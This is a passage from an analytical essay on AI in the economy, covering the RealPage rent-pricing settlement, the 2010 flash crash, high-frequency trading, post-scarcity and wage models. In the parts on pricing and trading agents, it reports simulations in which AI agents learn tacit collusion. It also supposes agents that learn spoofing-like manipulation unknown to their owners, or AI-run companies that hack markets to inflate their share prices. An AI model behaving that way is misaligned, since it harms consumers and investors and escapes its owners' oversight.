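The largest American case was easier to bring because the competing landlords shared a supplier, RealPage, whose software recommends rents. In 2022 a ProPublica investigation described how landlords were using the software, and legal experts said the result could resemble a cartel. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and also sued six large landlords. It alleged that RealPage collected private data from competing landlords and used the data to align rents. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, because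 the competitors are connected through a company in the middle even if they never talk to each other.

The case ended without a trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement prohibits RealPage from using competitively sensitive information in its software to set rents. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned prices between competitors, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

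RealPage admitted nothing, and no court decided whether its software had broken the law. The company told The Real Deal (2025) that its data had pushed rents lower, and that the settlement would "bless" its products. The law firm Taft similarly tells landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they can carry on mostly as before.

Keppo and colleagues see their finding about unequal data as support for the government's case. But they gave one of two sellers less data than the other, while the settlement restricts the data behind the software for every landlord who uses it. Their experiment doesn't show how much rents would fall.

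California and New York have since tightened their own laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. The law bans using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing anyone into adopting the prices the method recommends. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the sellers.

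New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends prices, even if the data is public. Another New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but it does not address collusion.

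Neither California nor New York clearly prohibits what the agents did in the experiments. If two shops in California use separate agents that learn to keep prices high, a court would still need to find an agreement or coercion. New York's law covers rent, so it wouldn't apply to the shops. RealPage could be sued because it connected the landlords, but independent AI agents might produce similar prices without that connection.

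### Buyers with agents of their own

Buyers will have agents too, and because these agents can compare prices with little effort, they make cheating on a cartel more tempting. Suppose two shops each sell 50 kettles a week at a profit of $10 per kettle, and one shop cuts its price by a few cents. If only a fifth of the other shop's customers notice and switch, the cheaper shop gains ten sales a week, worth about $100 in profit. If agents send all of those customers to the cheaper shop, it gains 50 sales, worth about $500.

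The condition for collusion, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, assumes that every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Perfect price comparison therefore doesn't rule out collusion, even among 3,800 sellers that change their prices daily. Public prices can even help sellers collude. The German disclosure rules let drivers find cheap petrol, but they also let each station's software detect every price cut nearby.

Buyers' agents could do more by changing how people buy. They could ask each seller for a private offer, so that a seller could lower its price without its rivals finding out and punishing it. They could also pool their users' orders and buy a whole year's supply in one contract. A seller that undercut the others would then win a year's profit before its rivals could respond. In the earlier example, this would lower the maximum number of sellers that could collude from 3,800 to 11. That would help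 in a market with 50 sellers, but in theory four sellers could still collude. We can't tell from the experiments how well any of this would work, because the customers in them follow a fixed formula and never bargain.

Pooling works best if a few companies buy for a very large number of people, which gives those companies power of their own. Meta's Muse already places about half the agent orders on Forter's network. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes a contest between households and firms over who keeps the savings from AI agents. If Meta used Muse to negotiate a 10% discount and charged a 9% fee, it would keep most of the savings.

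## Financial markets run by algorithms

Finance is the part of the economy where machines already act faster than people can follow. Programs have done a large share of the trading on financial exchanges for well over a decade, and they react to each other within millionths of a second. Most of these programs follow fairly simple rules, though, and people still choose many of the investments.

### What financial markets do for people

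Companies need money to build factories before they have anything to sell, and savers want their money to grow. A pension fund that buys new shares in a battery company helps pay for its factory. Most trading is in existing shares, so the company gets nothing from it directly. But savers buy new shares more willingly if they can sell them later, and a company with a high share price can raise money more cheaply. Share prices therefore affect which companies expand. Markets also let people share risk. A farmer who couldn't survive a fall in the price of wheat can sell the crop in advance to someone who could.

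Trading can be profitable without doing any of this. Suppose news raises the value of a share from $100.00 to $100.10. A trader who reacts a thousandth of a second before others can buy 10,000 shares at the old price and gain $1,000. The price would have reached $100.10 a moment later anyway, so the trade only moves $1,000 from the sellers to the trader. A trader who spends a month discovering that a company has hidden its debts also profits at other people's expense, but by selling the shares she makes it harder for a bad company to raise money.

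### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour in what is now called the flash crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator, the CFTC, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every trade in the market where the crash started.

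That market trades the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous, and the main share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when the sudden fall began.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

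*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program's sales increased trading volume, which made the program sell faster. The strength of the loop depends on how often other traders resell what they buy. If each contract the program sells leads to five contracts of trading, the program sells another 0.45 contracts in the next minute, then about 0.2, and the total comes to about 1.8 times the original sale. If each contract leads to 12, the program sells another 1.08, and its sales keep growing until it has nothing left to sell.

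At first, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the selling. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures fell by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, passing many of them back and forth, but ended up with only about 200 more. By then the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. A market can evidently have very heavy trading and almost no liquidity, the ability to sell quickly without pushing the price down much.

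At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

Many individual shares kept falling. Small investors had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped below a certain level, and these orders reached the market when hardly anybody was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

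### The dispute over the cause

The official report treats the fund's sale as the trigger. Waddell & Reed, the company behind the sale, denied that its trades had caused the fall, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders panicked during the crash and found that their trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell. Just 16 of more than 15,000 accounts were high-frequency traders, and they had done about 34% of the trading on the three days before the crash. But they never held many contracts for long. Even together with slower intermediaries, they held no more than 6,000 at any time, while during the fall large investors sold about 34,000 more than other large investors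 bought. On ordinary days, the high-frequency traders bought so often that they may have seemed able to absorb heavy selling, but they resold nearly everything within moments.

High-frequency traders also made the fall worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped sharply. A 2014 version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues concludes that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of everyone else.

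There are several rival explanations for the crash. One group of economists found unusual order patterns hours beforehand. Another suspects that the normal link between the futures and a fund tracking the same index broke down. The data company Nanex argued that the selling program only placed orders that waited for a buyer, which would make the program harder to blame. But two economists who studied its trades found that half of its orders were to sell immediately at the market price.

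The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* criticizes the official report for never explaining why fast traders who wanted to get rid of contracts bought 200 more. But 200 is close to zero compared with the 27,000 they traded, roughly as expected of firms that had no room for more. Most of these accounts are compatible. Together they describe a seller who ignored the price, a market with few patient buyers, and fast programs that spread the effect before people could respond.

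### The race for speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges for much of the effort traders put into speed. An exchange normally handles orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Market makers constantly offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between the two prices. When news arrives, a market maker tries to cancel its old offers while its rivals try to accept them first. If it faces five equally fast rivals, a rival gets there first five times out of six. The market maker covers these losses by widening the gap, so ordinary investors pay more.

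On normal days in the E-mini data, high-frequency traders made 34% of the purchases that accepted a standing offer, but 58% of those made just before the price rose.

Each firm can gain by being slightly faster, but once the others catch up, they have all spent money on speed for nothing. The mid-ocean trading platforms that puzzled Alexander would be another step in this race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured the race's cost using exchange messages, which record failed attempts to trade as well as completed trades. For each share in Britain's FTSE 100 index, traders raced about once a minute. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

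The races cost investors about 0.005% of the value of their trades, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. A saver would not notice this, but it adds up to about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design without races would make liquidity 17% cheaper.

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A lead of a thousandth of a second would matter only if the news arrived in the last thousandth of a second before an auction, or about 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the rivals would all be bidding in the same auction. If five of them knew that a share was worth $100.10, they would bid against each other until the seller got close to that price. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argue that batching would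 also make small flash crashes less likely, because more buyers and sellers would be waiting at any moment and computers would have time to keep up.

Taiwan offers some evidence, because its stock exchange made the opposite change. In March 2020 it switched from auctions lasting about five seconds to continuous trading, according to The Trade. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that losses to better-informed traders rose substantially after the switch, and that reductions in other trading costs only partly offset this. Volume also rose, probably because traders were racing to be faster.

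Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same event. It finds that the gaps between buying and selling prices narrowed, liquidity increased and prices became steadier. Citadel Securities is a market maker and has an interest in the result. The paper uses Hong Kong as a comparison because the pandemic had increased trading everywhere, but the pandemic may have affected the two markets differently. Taiwan's old auctions also lasted about 50 times as long as the ones Budish and colleagues propose, so we can't learn much from either study about auctions every tenth of a second.

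Automation has benefited investors too. Computers can quote prices for thousands of shares at once, and small savers now trade far more cheaply than when human dealers handled every order. Investors would probably keep most of that gain if trading were slowed by a tenth of a second. The race for speed could also spread beyond finance. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that people's AI agents may negotiate with each other at ever higher speed to get better deals.

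### Stopping the market

Circuit breakers are rules that stop trading when a price moves too far too quickly. The one that stopped trading in the E-mini is triggered when the price is about to jump by more than six index points. In effect, the exchange dealt with the crash by holding one batch auction, since traders could place, change and cancel orders during the five-second pause and the market then reopened with an auction.

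After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges to introduce similar pauses for individual shares. The case for them is strongest when a price has fallen only because sellers arrived before buyers. In slides published by the SEC (2010), the May 2010 rebound begins at the start of the pause in futures trading. The price might have recovered anyway, and the pause did nothing to stop the fall in individual shares.

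A circuit breaker can also make a sell-off worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% fall. As prices fell, investors had a reason to sell before the market closed, and it closed early on two of the first four trading days. Regulators then suspended the rule. Taiwan recently shortened its trading pauses after investors complained that they couldn't adjust their holdings during a sell-off, though analysts warned of bigger price swings, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity*.

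A five-second pause in trading is long enough for programs to enter new orders but too short for a person to find out what is happening. Longer pauses give people some control if someone still understands the market well enough to use the time.

### When AI agents choose the investments

The program that sold the E-mini contracts only carried out a decision people had made. An AI agent managing a fund could also decide what to buy, when to sell and how much to borrow. If many funds used the same model, they might all make the same decision at once.

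Suppose 100 funds each decide whether to buy or sell 1,000 E-mini contracts. If they decide independently and each is as likely to buy as to sell, the typical gap between buying and selling is about 10,000 contracts. If they all use the same model and its output is to sell, the gap is 100,000. The intermediaries in the market in 2010 could absorb a gap of about 6,000.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) warns that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Similar decisions are harmless, even useful, when the model is right, because prices adjust quickly to real news. AI agents might also prevent some crashes. During the crash of May 2010, many people stopped buying because they couldn't tell whether something terrible had happened. An agent that could check the news in a second might have recognised that a sound company's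 shares were a bargain at a penny, but it could only have helped if it had money available and its owner allowed it to buy in a panic.

Manipulation is another danger. The Bank of England warns that a trading model could learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and then act in ways that make stress more likely. In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel, to mislead other traders. American authorities said that his orders had contributed to the flash crash. The offence depends on intention, so the law may be hard to apply to an agent that finds the same tactic by trial and error without its owner's knowledge.

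AI traders may also learn to collude, much as sellers' pricing programs do. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced well-informed traders with learning programs in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs earned more than they would have under competition, partly through the threat of punishment and partly because bad early experiences taught them to avoid trading aggressively.

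Collusion among traders makes prices less informative. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110. If they compete, they buy heavily and the price soon approaches $110. If both buy slowly instead, the price may stay near $102 for some time while they keep buying from people who don't know what the share is worth. Meanwhile the company finds it harder to raise money than it should.

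### A share price as a goal in itself

A share price is useful because it reflects what investors expect a company to earn. A company told to maximise its share price can do so by earning more or by manipulating the price directly. Suppose a better battery would cost $50 million to develop and add $60 million to the company's market value, while a misleading announcement would add the same amount for $1 million. A manager who cares only about the share price would make the announcement. Some human executives have gone to prison for doing this.

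In his essay on Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines AI-run companies hacking the stock market's computers to set their own share prices, perhaps to infinity, and then never doing anything again. He considers this one of the more hopeful outcomes, because a company that has reached its goal has no reason to harm anyone.

An infinite share price would be worthless to a human owner, since nobody could pay it. Owners who wanted to spend their wealth would notice quickly and object, if they still had the power to replace the company's management. It would be harder to notice a milder version, in which funds run by AI agents bought shares mainly because they predicted that other funds would buy them. High share prices would then let those companies build more factories cheaply. In a financialised economy, production could drift towards whatever the funds' models selected. But factories that make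 things nobody wants lose money, so share prices would hold up only as long as new investors kept covering the losses.

### Instability and drift

Tomašev and colleagues treat the flash crash as a warning about economies run by AI, because a similar crash among AI agents could spill over into the human economy unless something separated the two. That is a good reason to fear instability, but the crash is poor evidence that markets are drifting away from human purposes. The fund was trying to protect its investors' savings. Its program followed people's instructions, though badly, and most prices recovered within the hour.

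The race for speed fits the idea of drift better. It goes on throughout calm trading days, and it takes money and engineers' time but hardly helps anyone outside the race. The waste is small, at about $5 billion a year. Alexander wrote that he didn't know whether there was any limit to how much of an economy could consist of this kind of activity. The race for speed does have a limit, because the winners' profits come from other traders, who would trade less or move to another exchange if their losses became too large.

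Collusion among AI traders and the pursuit of higher share prices could do more damage than a crash, because they affect which companies get money to expand. Both can happen without a crash, and circuit breakers would not stop either. So far, the evidence for such collusion comes from simulations. People already manipulate share prices, and AI agents might continue the practice.

A crash could also speed up the shift of wealth from people to accumulators, such as automated funds. In the earlier example of unequal saving, people held 90% of all wealth and accumulators held 10%. Suppose that during a crash people sold a tenth of their holdings to the accumulators at half price, and prices then recovered. People's share would fall to 85.5%, about the same drop as 14 years of unequal saving would cause. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled only trades priced at least 60% away from pre-crash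 levels, so sales at half price would have stood.

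## What post-scarcity would and would not provide

People might not mind owning a shrinking share of the world's wealth if everything they wanted cost almost nothing. In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, repeated a remark he had seen online that humans have spent centuries learning to manage scarcity and now have to learn quickly how to manage "abundance" (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has predicted "no poverty in the future", according to Futurism's *Big Spenders*. Both men sell the technology they expect to bring this about, so they gain if investors and governments believe them, but the argument for abundance is much older than their companies.

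### What the word means

Post-scarcity is a condition in which most goods people want cost so little that income hardly limits access to them. Tap water in a rich country comes close, because people on almost any income can drink as much as they like without thinking about the bill. Economists call any good with a price above zero scarce, including tap water, so everything in a post-scarcity economy could still be scarce in their sense.

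The definition compares prices with incomes, so post-scarcity is different from full automation, fast growth and equality, which people often confuse it with. Machines could do all the work in a country where most people have no income and can't buy a loaf of bread even for ten cents. Total output can rise quickly without people benefiting, and the loop of steel and robots grows fastest when people get nothing. Post-scarcity also doesn't require equal shares, since a landlord with a thousand houses and her poorest tenant could both have all the food, clothes and medicine they want.

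Altman also distinguishes abundance from full automation, at least in public. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* takes its title from his description of OpenAI's plans.

### The case for it

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030, if there were no major wars or large increase in population. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel only because we want to be above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, but that absolute needs could soon be met. People might then work 15 hours a week, mainly because they would want something to do.

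Keynes was right about incomes, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in population. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). At that rate, it would have risen about 6.7-fold between 1930 and 2026. If hourly pay had risen as much, 15 hours of work would now buy about twice what a 48-hour week bought in 1930.

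Yet hardly anyone works 15 hours a week. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. People also want things that didn't exist in 1930, and many need a full week's pay to cover the rent.

The argument today is that AI could go much further than the machines Keynes knew, because more robots, unlike more hammers, don't require more workers to use them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI and dexterous robots replace nearly all skilled labour, industry could double in size many times without running short of workers.

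In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, the economist Tom Cunningham uses a standard growth model and assumes that AI can do every task a person can, including physical ones through robots, and that the number of AI workers doubles each year. He puts growth at a third a year, but his model gives a higher figure. If labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59%. Some of the extra output is also invested in more machines, and before long total output doubles roughly every year. Cunningham calculates that output would more than double within five years even if companies adopted AI so slowly that they closed only 3.5% of the gap to their potential output each year.

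Labour receives around 60% of American income, so if all work became free and nothing else changed, the average product would get at most about 60% cheaper. The rest of the price pays for equipment, buildings, land, minerals and profit. If robots also built the equipment and buildings, and competition kept profits low, the price would fall towards the cost of energy, materials and land.

Some things that people value highly could become cheap. Good tutoring and careful medical diagnosis are expensive today mostly because they take an expert's time. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI research gave people several more decades of healthy life, the better health could be worth more than the extra economic growth.

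### Tasks that hold back the rest

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that growth will take off much more slowly because production has weak links. For example, a factory with unlimited designs produces nothing if there is no one to install the machines.

Suppose an economy depends on two tasks, thinking and lifting, in this way:

output = 1 / (1/thinking + 1/lifting)

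With 2 units each of thinking and lifting, output is 1. If AI raises thinking to 20 units, output rises to 1.82. If thinking becomes unlimited, output rises only to 2, because lifting hasn't changed. Jones and Tonetti use a general version of this formula, in which total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is unlimited, as long as the tasks can't easily substitute for each other.

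Computing is their best historical example. In the article that Conversable Economist summarises, Jones says a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but American growth has stayed at about 2%.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, which is impossible. The model allows this because it contains only machines and labour, with no land or minerals to limit growth. The numbers are preliminary, and they depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

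Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that growth in Jones's fastest scenario, 13% a year by 2040, is too low. It expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner. Cunningham replies that tasks that need people can be a bottleneck only until AI can do everything people can. Jones and Tonetti would probably agree, since growth also explodes in their model once machines take over the last weak links. The disagreement is mostly about when that will happen.

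Post-scarcity might never happen. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. If even one essential task of this kind can't be automated at any cost, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is. The paper assumes, but doesn't show, that some tasks can't be automated. Washing a frail patient may be one today, but there is no obvious reason why robots would always be bad at it.

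In the meantime, work that only people can do may become more expensive. A care home has to pay its staff enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid jobs, even if each carer looks after no more patients than before. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links, the tasks that limit total output, earn high returns because they are scarce.

### A household's budget

Suppose a household spends $4,000 a month: $2,800 on things that machines can make, such as food, clothes and entertainment, and $1,200 on the land under its home and care from people. If the prices of the things machines can make fall by 90%, the same purchases cost $280, and the household's total falls to $1,480, or 37% of what it was. If the prices of land and care also triple, the total is $3,880, or 97% of the original.

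| Price of the other 30% | Cost of the old basket if 70% of it gets 90% cheaper | Cost of the old basket if 70% of it becomes free |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 37% | 30% |
| Doubles | 67% | 60% |
| Triples | 97% | 90% |

After the first 90% price cut, making the automated goods free saves only another 7% of the old budget. Changes in rent and the price of care matter much more. A household whose income fell by more than 63% could not afford even the cheapest basket in the first column.

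A simple economy can produce the tripling. Suppose everyone in a town has the same $4,000 a month and buys the same amount of automated goods as before. After paying for them, each household now has $3,720 left instead of $1,200, and uses it to bid for the same homes and the same hours of care. The price of homes and care rises to 3.1 times its old level. The old basket of automated goods, housing and care still costs $4,000, and the whole gain goes to landlords and carers.

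If people instead buy ten times as many automated goods, they still spend $2,800 on them, and rents don't change. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) generalizes this with a model in which automation raises the total rent on goods in fixed supply only if it reduces total spending on automated goods. Song used AI tools extensively and says the proofs still need a final human check, but this result follows almost directly from the assumption that people divide the rest of their spending in fixed proportions.

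When a good gets cheaper, its share of spending can fall or hold steady. People in rich countries spend a much smaller share of their income on food than their great-grandparents did, because they don't eat enough extra food to offset the lower prices. As computers got cheaper, people bought so many more that information technology's share of American output has stayed at roughly 3% to 5% since 1985, according to Jones's slides.

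The household would also be better off than the percentages in the table suggest. A family with $4,000 could move to a smaller flat and have far more of everything else. People who like gadgets and films would gain much more from this than a family of five living in two rooms.

### Land and energy

AI can't create more land, but it can change which land people want. Homes near offices are expensive partly because people have to commute. If they no longer had to, some families would move to cheaper places, and land in city centres could lose value.

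Energy is harder to assess. People use roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Earth's surface receives about 5,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would exceed that sunlight in a little over 12 years. Using 90% less energy per unit of output would delay this by only about three years. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually stop the growth he describes.

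But 12 doublings would multiply output about 4,000 times, far more than anyone needs to live well. Energy limits would therefore stop growth long after there was enough for everyone. Those limits still threaten people who have to bid against machines for energy or land.

### Goods that can't be plentiful

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, whose value depends on other people not having them. If everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody gets a better view. A quiet beach stops being quiet when everyone can afford to go there, and a university can't put more than a tenth of its students in the top tenth.

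AI could make such contests more expensive without changing who wins. Suppose 1,000 children compete for 100 places at a school, and each family pays $2,000 for an AI tutor to get ahead. The families spend $2 million in total, and the children may benefit by learning more, but the school still has 100 places. If tutoring then becomes free, ambitious parents will look for another advantage.

Even reputation can act as money. In Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, nobody lacks material goods, so the characters compete for "whuffie", a running score of how highly other people think of them. Popular characters get more chances to do things that make them more popular, much as rich people get more chances to invest.

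A society can end poverty even if positional goods remain scarce. Someone with enough food, good medical care and a decent home isn't poor just because another person has the house by the lake. Scarce positional goods are a more serious problem when people must outcompete others to meet a basic need, for example if the only safe neighbourhoods are exclusive ones.

### Frase's four futures

Abundance also does not determine who benefits from it. In *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay for the magazine Jacobin, Peter Frase assumes that machines have made human labour unnecessary, then asks whether energy and materials are plentiful and whether people are equals or ruled by an elite.

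| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism: people take what they want and work only at what they enjoy | Rentism: owners of patents and copyrights charge for goods that cost almost nothing to make |
| Scarcity | Socialism: everyone gets an allowance of energy and materials, and can trade it | Exterminism: the rich no longer need the poor, and wall them off or kill them |

Rentism is the most awkward case for people who expect technology to end scarcity. Suppose a household machine can make a coat for $1, but the owner of the design charges $50 for permission. The coat is scarce only because of the law. Most people in this society would not have post-scarcity as defined above, although the machines could provide it. Frase sees a weakness in rentism, because customers without jobs can't keep paying the fees. The owners as a group might want the government to tax them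 and give the money to the public to spend, but each would rather the others paid the tax. Patents also expire, usually after 20 years, so rentism needs a steady supply of new designs that people prefer to the free old ones.

Frase calls the four futures simplified types and says real societies fall somewhere in between. People remain in charge in all four, but in an ascended economy, output could be plentiful and the machines could keep all of it.

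Abundance makes it much cheaper to provide for everyone. If output per person rose 100-fold, 1% of it would give everyone today's average income. Alexander's hope that every citizen would get some shares in an ascended economy depends on wealth of this kind. Quartz quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that "radical abundance" works only if it is "distributed fairly", which he regards as more of a political question.

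Owners might refuse to part with even 1% if they want what Frase argues some hedge fund managers want, which is rank and power over other people. These managers earn a billion dollars in a year, more than anyone can spend on himself, and still work for more. One person can gain rank or power only if others have less of it. An owner who wants only comfort loses almost nothing by sharing, but one who wants servants needs other people to stay poor enough to take the job.

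### Life without necessary work

Keynes thought that filling their free time would be humanity's "permanent problem". He quoted the epitaph of an old cleaning woman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever and ever, while others in heaven did the singing. He wrote that life would be bearable only for those who joined in the singing, and that few people can sing. He also thought that most of the idle rich of his day had failed at leisure.

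If machines took over only paid work, people would still have children to raise, meals to cook and bodies to keep fit. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if technology could do all of that better too. A drug might keep people as fit as running does, and parents might wonder whether a robot would bring up their child better than they could. He thinks life could still be good, because people can enjoy things for their own sake and set themselves goals, as they do in games. Some purposes also depend on a particular person, as when a woman wants her brother to come to her wedding and a robot can't go in his place.

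Existing hobbies support Bostrom more than Keynes. Many people who don't sing especially well join amateur choirs, even though they can listen to better singers for almost nothing. Many retired people are also content without jobs, while unemployed people often aren't. The difference is partly money and partly that retired people aren't expected to work.

Altman warned in 2014 of "a new idle class", but by 2025 he was predicting that people would find new ways to be useful and to compete, according to Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*. The later prediction is more appealing to the public, though it may also be more accurate.

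People might want to keep some work even if machines could do it better. Citizens who inspect what AI-run companies do, argue about it and vote on it have a purpose that a game can't give them, because their decisions affect other people. If they stopped because the machines seemed to be managing well, they would also lose the practice needed to change the economy's course.

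## Who owns the machines and receives the income

Most people get their share of what the economy produces by working. Machines that could do any job would change what that work is worth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the effect on wages and finds that they needn't fall on average, but would shrink toward zero as a share of total income.

### Why wages would stop keeping up

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that for every kind of work some finite amount of computing can replace a person, and that the total amount of computing keeps growing without limit. The amount needed to replace a good therapist may be enormous, and for physical jobs it includes the energy to run a robot.

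He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or delivering goods. Other work, which may include live performance and hospitality, is supplementary. Companies eventually automate all the bottlenecks, because a fixed number of workers would otherwise limit growth. They may leave some supplementary work to people.

From then on, computing sets the price of labour. Suppose it takes 3 units of computing to replace an accountant, and each extra unit adds $10,000 a year to output. Hiring her frees 3 units for other uses, so she is worth $30,000 a year to an employer. If she asks for $40,000, the employer will buy the computing instead. In general:

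wage = A × α

Here α is the computing needed to replace the worker in the most demanding task she can do, and A is the output from one more unit of computing. Computing never becomes worthless in the model, because once machines can do all the bottleneck work, more computing always produces more output. People in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less than this formula gives, because at a higher wage automating their jobs would be profitable.

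In the long run neither A nor α grows with the economy, so wages level off while output keeps rising. Suppose 100 units of computing could replace all the workers in a country. If the country has 100 units of computing, workers earn half of all income. If it has 1,900 units they earn 5%, and if it has 9,900 they earn 1%. Total wages are the same in all three cases.

Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of today's computers. Computing could in principle reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the human contribution negligible. These figures are little help in predicting when that might happen, because an AI system may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

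Restrepo also proves that workers' total wages can't fall below their level before AI. If they did, workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to bid against data centres for them. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, since AI would help to expand the supply of both, and wages plus income from land would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, leaving workers who own no land worse off.

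Individual workers can lose a lot even if the total rises. When computing is scarce, companies automate gradually, which gives people time to change jobs. But if computing is plentiful and software suddenly becomes able to do the last remaining task in an occupation, pay in that occupation drops at once to the cost of the computing needed to do the work.

### Four households after tenfold growth

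An example with invented numbers shows how much ownership would matter. If output rises tenfold and the labour share falls from 60% to 5%, then for every 100 of old output, wages fall from 60 to 50 and capital income rises from 40 to 950. This is slightly harsher than Restrepo's model allows, because total wages fall by 17%. A labour share of 6% would have kept them level.

Suppose the average household used to receive 100, and each household's wages and capital income change in line with the national totals. In the last column, the government also taxes capital income at 20% and shares out the revenue equally.

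| Old income | New income | New income with the levy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 from wages | 83 | 273 |
| 95 from wages, 5 from capital | 198 | 364 |
| 60 from wages, 40 from capital | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 from capital | 2,375 | 2,090 |

The levy gives each household 190, or 1.9 times the old average income. The household that lives entirely on capital loses 12% of its new income but is still about 21 times richer than before.

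A household breaks even if just 0.73% of its original income came from capital. For a family with an income of $60,000 a year, that is about $440 in capital income, or roughly $8,700 of assets earning 5%, which is more than many families have.

They would also need to own the right assets. If the second household's 5 came from companies whose profits only doubled, it would end up with 89 instead of 198. Its capital income would keep pace with everyone else's only if it reinvested as much as other owners.

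### When a smaller share becomes too little

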